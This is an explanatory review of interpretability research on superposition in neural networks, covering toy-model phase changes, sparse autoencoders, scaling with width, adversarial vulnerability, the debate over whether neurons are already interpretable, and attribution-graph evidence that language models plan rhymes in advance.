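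The list was missing an arrangement that is sometimes the best one, in which both features point in the same direction with weights of about 1/√2 each. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found it by solving the case without a bias exactly, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. The two features become indistinguishable in this arrangement, and the network outputs their average for both. When the features are equally important, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for opposite directions, so the shared direction is better when p is above 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights can move smoothly between two of the original arrangements, so not every boundary is a jump. This explains a blurred area in the measured diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

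The experiments are easy to repeat. McGrath and a team at Redwood Research each reproduced the phase diagrams, and two OpenAI researchers reproduced several of the other results. They all wrote their own code, working from an early draft.

Another experiment in the paper looks more like a test of a prediction. In superposition, small changes to many unrelated features can add up to a large error in one important feature, so a network should become easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to its input as superposition increases. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The increase is easy to predict if one accepts the account of interference, so the close match is more informative.

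### Pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra

The best-known result from the toy model is that features arrange themselves in regular shapes, and this was a discovery. The team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and plotted the number of dimensions per feature as the features became sparser. They were surprised that the curve flattened out at 1 and at 1/2. To find out why, they defined the dimensionality of a single feature as

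Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. Two features in an opposite pair each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. When the team plotted every feature separately, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponded to a shape:

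| Dimensionality | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Four features as a tetrahedron in three dimensions |
| 2/3 | Three features as a triangle in two dimensions |
| 1/2 | Two features as an opposite pair in one dimension |
| 2/5 | Five features as a pentagon in two dimensions |
| 3/8 | Eight features as a square antiprism in three dimensions |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. Minimising the toy model's loss is mathematically similar to this problem, but with an unusual law of repulsion, if a fixed number of features all have length 1 and there is no bias.

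Using the Thomson problem to predict the fractions would have given some wrong values. Five electrons on a sphere form two triangular pyramids joined at the base, which suggests five features with a dimensionality of 3/5 each. The team instead found features with dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2. They explained afterwards that the double pyramid combines a triangle with an opposite pair at right angles to it, and that features in one part do not interfere with features in the other.

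Changes in the features' geometry can also occur where the losses of two solutions cross. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best networks arrange the features in a regular pentagon. As the team made one feature rarer, the pentagon first became distorted. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, but the team found this by plotting the losses of many trained networks, not by calculating it in advance. They also say the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and think it is probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

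### Dividing up capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proposed a more general explanation for the sharp changes. They treat a feature's dimensionality, which they call its capacity, as a share of a total that cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Training should move capacity to wherever a little more would lower the loss most. Several features then share a dimension if extra capacity brings diminishing returns, while each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing if it brings increasing returns. This explains why many features in the original experiments had a dimensionality of exactly 0 or 1, but those results were already known.

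Scherlis and colleagues switched to a different toy model to make exact calculations possible. This model must compute a weighted sum of squares with too few neurons. They showed that superposition can occur in this model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is high when most of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so superposition requires p to be below 0.6.

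Trained networks with six features and three neurons closely matched the calculated diagram. The general shape was the same when the team replaced squaring with ReLU or GeLU, a smoother function, though the exact calculation covers neither. This modestly supports the general argument about returns.

The exact boundaries don't carry over to the original toy model. With six features and three neurons, the calculation implies that a feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others always gets its own dimension. In an original model of the same size, Scherlis and colleagues found features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Capacity also stays close to 1/2 over a large region of the original model, because features form opposite pairs, whereas it changes smoothly in the new one.

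### From pentagon to hexagon

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated a number for the original model and then measured it. They studied six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time, and asked how the best shape depends on n, the number of training examples.

Their theory, called singular learning theory, does not follow a single network through training. It considers all possible weights at once and gives each set a probability based on how well it explains the examples, together with a starting assumption called the prior. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior. For each shape, the theory gives an approximate score, and the shape with the lowest score has the most probability:

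score = nL + λ log n + c

L is the shape's loss. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, which here is roughly the number of quantities that the weights must match exactly. The constant c comes mainly from the prior. Since nL grows faster than λ log n, the dominant shapes should change from simple ones with high loss to complex ones with low loss as the number of examples increases.

| Shape | Loss L | Complexity λ | Constant c |
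|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, one feature ignored | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The two scores are equal at n ≈ 601. To test this, the team drew samples from the posterior for ten random datasets at each size and classified the shapes. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

The match is impressive, but it depends on the constant c, without which the scores would cross at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood, and they assumed that the prior contributes most. The score is also reliable only for large n, and they do not draw strong conclusions from the results below 400 examples. So there is better evidence that the transition exists than that the theory predicts its location.

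Ordinary training behaved differently. When the team started networks near a four-sided shape, the loss stayed level for a while, dropped suddenly and levelled off again. The levels matched shapes on the team's list, and estimated complexity rose with each drop, as the theory suggests. But the team never saw a network go from a pentagon to a hexagon, so a network can evidently stay in a shape that is not the best one available. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon.

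The team suggests that every sudden change in training has a counterpart in the posterior, though not every change in the posterior has one in training. They found likely counterparts for all but two of the training changes they observed, and could not tell whether those two had any. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test at 601 examples because they had already seen the changes when they made it.

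### Memorised examples as features

The networks in the original experiments trained on unlimited fresh data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) instead trained the same model on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1% of the time, and the model usually had two hidden dimensions.

With few examples, the features looked like a shapeless scatter. But the training examples, when plotted, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, so the network was storing whole examples as if they were features. With 5,000 examples or more, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new data rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, a pattern known as double descent.

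Superposition gives a good reason to expect the first result. A memorised example is about as sparse as a feature can be, and no two examples occur together, so they cannot interfere. Henighan and colleagues make a similar argument in their introduction about language models that memorise text. However, they present the polygons and the double descent as findings and do not say they predicted them.

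Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, ran a better test. After seeing a draft of the paper, he asked what determines how much data the network needs before it switches to real features. The team offered two hypotheses. Jermyn tested both and published the results as a comment on the paper.

The first was that the network switches when it can no longer fit more examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay limits the size of its weights. If so, stronger weight decay should cause the switch at a smaller dataset size. Jermyn varied the weight decay, and the switch still happened at the same dataset size.

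The second was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can distinguish it from the others. If so, the required number of examples should be inversely proportional to how often each feature is active. Jermyn varied that frequency, and the networks switched when each feature had appeared roughly ten times. The pattern was less regular with more than two dimensions, and Jermyn doubted that this was the full explanation.

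The figure of ten is approximate. In a separate replication of the original experiment, Jermyn saw real features emerge at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, or about 20 appearances per feature instead of five. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, also reproduced the double descent with a tenth as many features.

### Networks with thousands of features

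In very large toy models, the regular shapes seem to matter less. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained networks with up to 8,192 equally important features. The overlaps between features looked like random noise. As the networks grew, all the features came to have nearly the same strength, bias and total interference.

From this observation they derived a formula for the loss that depends only on the strength of each feature, the bias and the typical amount of interference. If the formula is right, any weights that give the right values for these three numbers should give the same loss. They tested this by constructing weights without training, in a repeating pattern that looks like a Persian rug. The constructed network had essentially the same loss as the trained ones. This is a stronger test than fitting the formula to trained networks, because the constructed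 weights look nothing like the trained weights they derived the formula from.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) then found a different kind of phase change. They trained networks with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features well and ignored the others, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the team added dimensions, the share of features that the networks represented rose continuously to 100%. Earlier theories of large toy models had assumed that every feature gets a direction.

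The team developed its theory after seeing this, then used it to calculate how the critical number of dimensions m* should change with the average number of active features E:

m* ∝ E log(n/E)

Networks trained with different values of E matched the formula. Above the critical point, the loss also grew roughly with the square of E, as Cowsik and colleagues had calculated two years earlier. Mathematicians had already found the same expression for the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal, and Elhage and colleagues had discussed that result in connection with their model, which makes the formula for m* less surprising.

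### The toy-model predictions against the five questions

| Question | Two-feature phase diagram | Pentagon to hexagon | Data needed for real features | Critical number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the result? | No, the team had already noticed sharp changes | Unclear, the paper gives both together | Yes, by Jermyn's account | Only for new values of E |
| Follows from the mechanism? | Yes | Yes, but the location depends on an uncertain constant | Loosely, and without a number | Yes, but older mathematics gives the same expression |
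| Who ran the test? | The same team, then DeepMind and Redwood | The same team | An outside researcher | The same team |
| New models or data? | New runs of the same design | New random datasets | New feature frequencies | New values of E |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, if training had often got stuck | Yes | Yes, and the rival hypothesis did | Yes |

Jermyn's test of the second hypothesis is the most independent of these confirmations, because other people had proposed the hypothesis and the same set of experiments counted against their other idea. It is also the least exact, since the hypothesis predicted how the threshold should scale but not its value. Chen and colleagues made a prediction that was easier to prove wrong, because they calculated a specific number of examples. Someone else could check their calculation by using a different prior, which should move the transition by an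 amount that the theory predicts.

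## Whether real networks behave as the superposition models predict

The toy networks contained sparse features because the researchers generated the data that way. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to infer superposition in real networks from its consequences. The toy models suggest three:

1. If a layer stores sparse features in overlapping directions, a method that looks for sparse combinations should recover features that people can understand.
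2. If interference between those directions causes much of a language model's loss, that part of the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the model's width, the number of dimensions it uses to represent each token.
3. If small changes to many overlapping features can add up, superposition should make real networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

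All three have some support. But in October 2026, one of the researchers who first described superposition in a real network argued that they had misread the evidence for it.

### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its first half turns the activations x into a long list of feature values f, and its second half uses the list to rebuild x. Training minimises

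‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how strongly training pushes feature values towards zero.

In 2023, a team led by Hoagy Cunningham and an Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken independently used sparse autoencoders to extract features from small language models. The Anthropic team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and a rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 for how well a clear hypothesis explained them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12. Cunningham's team also found features easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

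Superposition had led both teams to expect readable features, a prediction that could have failed. But it soon became unclear whether the features they found belonged to the network or to the autoencoder. With a small autoencoder, the Anthropic team found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With a larger one, the team found three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. This is called feature splitting, and it means the number of features found depends partly on how many the researcher allows.

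Readable features are also weaker evidence than they first seemed. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe some sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

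Autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

Even a perfect set of readable features would not prove that their directions overlap. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen without superposition. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are only as many features as dimensions. An autoencoder could separate these features too, even though their directions don't overlap.

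### Loss and width

As language models get larger, their loss falls roughly as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to explain why. They made some features more common than others, as some words are in real text, and varied the number of dimensions m. They also found they could control superposition through weight decay without changing the data.

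With strong weight decay, the networks stored only the most common features, and the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features left out. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this total falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. How much a wider network helps therefore depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off in the data.

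Negative weight decay pushes each feature's direction towards length 1. With it, the networks stored every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps between the features' directions. When only feature j is active, the network's output for another feature i should be zero, but feature j adds about Wᵢ · Wⱼ to it, where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two features' directions. The squared error is about (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

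There is a limit to how small a network can make these overlaps. For ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 directions, the limit is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the squared overlap and the loss that comes from it. The trained toy networks followed this rule for several very different frequency distributions. Their loss fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest, with α above about 1.5.

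Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

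loss = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on size, such as the real unpredictability of text. The theory implies that a should be 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

It is impressive that such a simple model gets so close without its exponent being fitted to the data. But researchers had already published scaling laws for language models, including Chinchilla's, so this was not a novel prediction in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues also cite a theory that gives the same exponent without relying on superposition. In that theory, parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and a wider network averages more of them. The overlap measurement is weak evidence, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

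The wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues do not know how loss depends on depth, but they argue that the losses from width and depth should fall at similar rates if developers balance the two well. Training models that differ only in width would be a cleaner test.

### Interference and adversarial examples

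If features overlap, reading the value of feature j from a layer gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the value of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. The sum stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose many small changes that add up.

Suppose 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions and typically overlap by 0.032. An attacker can shift the reading of feature j by about 3.2 by changing each of the other features by 0.01, up or down, so that their effects on the reading add up. A change of the same overall length to feature j itself would shift the reading by only 1.

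Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial vulnerability rose with superposition in their toy networks, but they hesitated to extend the finding to real networks. Other theories already explained adversarial examples without superposition.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image classifier. In the toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the network was to fool. Training to resist attacks reduced superposition in both the toy models and ResNet18. The paper concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

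*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses the arrangement of features to predict which attacks will work. It tests these predictions on artificial data and on a transformer that classifies small images into ten categories. It also notes that many ordinary networks have more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096.

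The evidence from real networks is limited. Training ResNet18 to resist attacks may have made it stop using fragile features, leaving fewer to store. Superposition would then have fallen as a side effect of robustness, rather than being the cause of vulnerability. The evidence would be more convincing if reducing superposition by some other means made a real network harder to fool. Neither paper's real-network experiments involve a language model.

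### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons that had led researchers to propose it. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced superposition using the image classifier InceptionV1. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

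The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, adds that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects inhibit it.

The example that introduced superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to Leiphone, he found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

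Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. One such tool generated an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, but these images often contained traces of cats and dogs because the training set had so many pictures of them. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

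Leiphone also describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut an InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader range of related shapes. For example, one "curves and loops" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons for their features, one might expect unrelated features to share these neurons instead.

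This doesn't rule out superposition, because Tom McGrath found that toy networks can also merge features that are often active together. Neighbouring curve detectors could merge for a similar reason. Superposition less easily explains why none of the ten neurons seems to have picked up something unrelated.

Neurons in many recent language models can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one function.

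Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Such chains are plausible, but a researcher who knows where a neuron ended up could probably construct one between almost any two things. Popper made a similar complaint about Adler, whose theory could explain every patient after the fact. Cammarata does say he has watched neurons develop this way during training. Using an early snapshot to predict what a neuron will respond to next would be a better test.

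### Predicting when a neuron will fire

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose layers contain many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. When the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others.

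AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested whether another model could use these descriptions to predict and control the neurons:

- **Detection.** It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing an ablated neuron with these simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that the team considered repairable. This result applies to strong activations.
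- **Writing inputs.** It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are better tests than asking a person whether a neuron looks interpretable, because a description can make a wrong prediction about new text. But random passages make detection fairly easy. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to "something about Colorado" can probably distinguish a passage about Denver from one about cooking, but would find it harder with passages about Utah. Writing inputs is a more demanding test because the text is new. Even so, if a neuron responds to two things, a description that covers only one could still pass, because text written from it would activate the neuron.

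Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their descriptions of neurons work best when the neuron fires strongly.

### Replies to the Goodfire work

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron is readable, explaining a single prediction could therefore require a very large number of them.

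Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. A 2.9% rise in loss may not be small either, because, as Bushnaq warned about autoencoders, a slight rise in a good model's loss can undo the benefit of a lot of training.

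testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate dangerous behaviour in unusual situations, so the post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on all of these.

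Some researchers were unconvinced by the original essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

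Other teams have found evidence in favour of studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only at what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it helps produce the word "John". Some of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons may come from whether researchers judge neurons by their inputs or their outputs.

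The results from older image networks are less consistent. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, individual neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This could be another sign that old architectures were messy, as Cammarata thinks, but it does not show that the cause was the same.

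### What would fail if Cammarata is right

Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether the features can still be recovered. The directions may or may not match individual neurons. Neurons that each respond to a single feature are therefore evidence against superposition in the MLP layers, but not necessarily in the rest of a transformer.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information between layers, because compression is much more necessary there. She doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model is also more like the residual stream than like an MLP, which applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately. The toy model applies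 a ReLU to its outputs but not to its hidden dimensions, so there is no particular reason for features to line up with those dimensions.

If Cammarata is right about language models, superposition does not explain most polysemantic neurons, and researchers do not need autoencoders to understand MLP layers. The low scores the Anthropic team's rater gave neurons in 2023 may have been due to the small model or the tools available. Autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream, though doubts about whether they find the network's own features would remain.

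The width law would still hold, because it concerns the directions that represent tokens. A model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has to let these directions overlap, however cleanly its MLP neurons separate features. For the same reason, interference could still make a classifier vulnerable when it has more categories than dimensions in its final layer. The case for interference between hidden features would be weaker, since much of it assumes that hidden layers store many unrelated features together.

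### How novel and independent the tests were

Elhage and colleagues published the toy models and their general expectations before the autoencoder and adversarial tests. But they were cautious about adversarial examples in real networks and gave no number that a later experiment could contradict. The width law is more exact, but the scaling data were already available. None of the work discussed here includes a pre-registered test.

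Each result is also fairly loosely linked to superposition. Autoencoders can find readable features even when none overlap, other theories give the same exponent for width, and adversarial training may reduce superposition indirectly. Predicting particular attacks from the arrangement of features is more specific to superposition.

Other researchers ran many of these tests on new networks and data. Cunningham's team worked independently of Anthropic, and neither adversarial paper came from the team that built the original toy model. Goodfire's tests are less independent because it was testing its own neuron descriptions, but work by Arora and colleagues, and by Shone, Dunlap and colleagues, supports part of the argument using other methods.

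Each of the main claims could have failed its test, but some tests were much easier to pass. An autoencoder only had to produce features that looked sensible to a rater, while Liu and colleagues' theory had to match a particular exponent. Cammarata's 90% figure is hard to refute until researchers agree on what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans to test it with a labelling study, which would be more convincing if the criteria were published before labelling began.

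## Planning found in attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence one another as it responds to a particular prompt. A sparse autoencoder can list the features active in a layer, but it doesn't show how they lead to the model's next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. One graph suggested that the model had candidate rhymes ready for a line of verse before it wrote the line's first word.

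The team's explanation correctly predicted what would happen when they changed the candidate rhymes, but it did not predict the planning itself, since they had expected to find none. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in more than 20 open models.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

1. **Train a replacement for the MLP layers.** A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
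2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** The transcoder's outputs differ somewhat from those of the real MLPs. Researchers add the difference back as "error nodes" and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, because the corrections apply only to that prompt.
3. **Trace the influences.** With the attention patterns fixed, researchers can calculate how much each feature directly raises or lowers each later one. They work backwards from the output word, drop the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.
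4. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress some features or inject others, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

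The fourth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced the toy model's multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that still gave the right outputs. Training a transcoder to use few features can encourage this.

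Interventions don't remove the problem completely. Lindsey and colleagues' method holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so the effects within those layers automatically agree with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output. They also chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't relabel a feature to suit the result.

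The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours.

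### The carrot couplet

The team gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write this line by improvising, choosing each word in turn and finding a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected this. They thought one group of features would promote words that rhymed, another would promote words that made sense, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both groups promoted it. According to Anthropic, the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

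The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, and these later helped to produce the final word. The team then ran several interventions:

- **Suppressing a candidate.** With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".
- **Injecting another word.** With a "green" feature from a different poem added, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme.
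- **Changing the position.** Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" changed the final word only when the team did it at the newline. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- **Looking at the middle of the line.** A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit".

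The team sampled 500 lines per experiment to estimate the probabilities of different final words. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, when they injected "rabbit" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The paper prints one line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the scoring may have been a little lenient.

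The 70% figure measures how often an injected word takes effect, not how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They say the transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

### What the graph predicted

By the strict standard, the planning itself is a discovery, not a confirmed prediction. But the team had expected something else, so it is less likely that they saw planning because they were looking for it.

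The interventions tested predictions, but some tests were more informative than others. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature should make the model less likely to write "rabbit" on almost any account of what the feature does, so that result adds little. The test of position is better. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model towards the word "green", one would expect injecting it just before the end of the line to work at least as well as injecting it earlier. The injection worked only at the position where the graph located the plan.

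The result for the middle of the line comes closest to a novel prediction. The first graph showed only why the model wrote "rabbit" at the end. A model might store that word early and not use it until the end, but a plan should also affect the words leading up to it. The team looked for this effect with a second graph and then an intervention, and found it. They describe this as a question rather than a forecast, and the second graph already suggested the result of the intervention.

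### Could steering create the plan?

Researchers can steer the model by injecting "green" at the newline, but this doesn't show that the model uses the newline this way without intervention.

Suppression is a partial answer because it changes something already present in the model's normal run. But Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than removing it. Setting the feature to zero would be more convincing, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this on a simpler task in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave open Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it should be "accountant". When they set the features for the planned noun to zero, models that had been right became less likely to write "an".

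Hanna and Ameisen also tested two other explanations. Multiplying the planning features improved the models' performance, but multiplying random features by five did not, so the benefit did not come from disturbance in general. To test whether the "accountant" feature just happens to raise the score of "an" directly, they boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so the planning features work largely through other features that select the article.

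In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's activations at the rhyme word with those from a prompt ending in a different sound. The model often switched to the new rhyme. It almost never produced that rhyme when they inserted zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, which rules out general disruption as the cause. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the influence might still exist only when they patch the activations.

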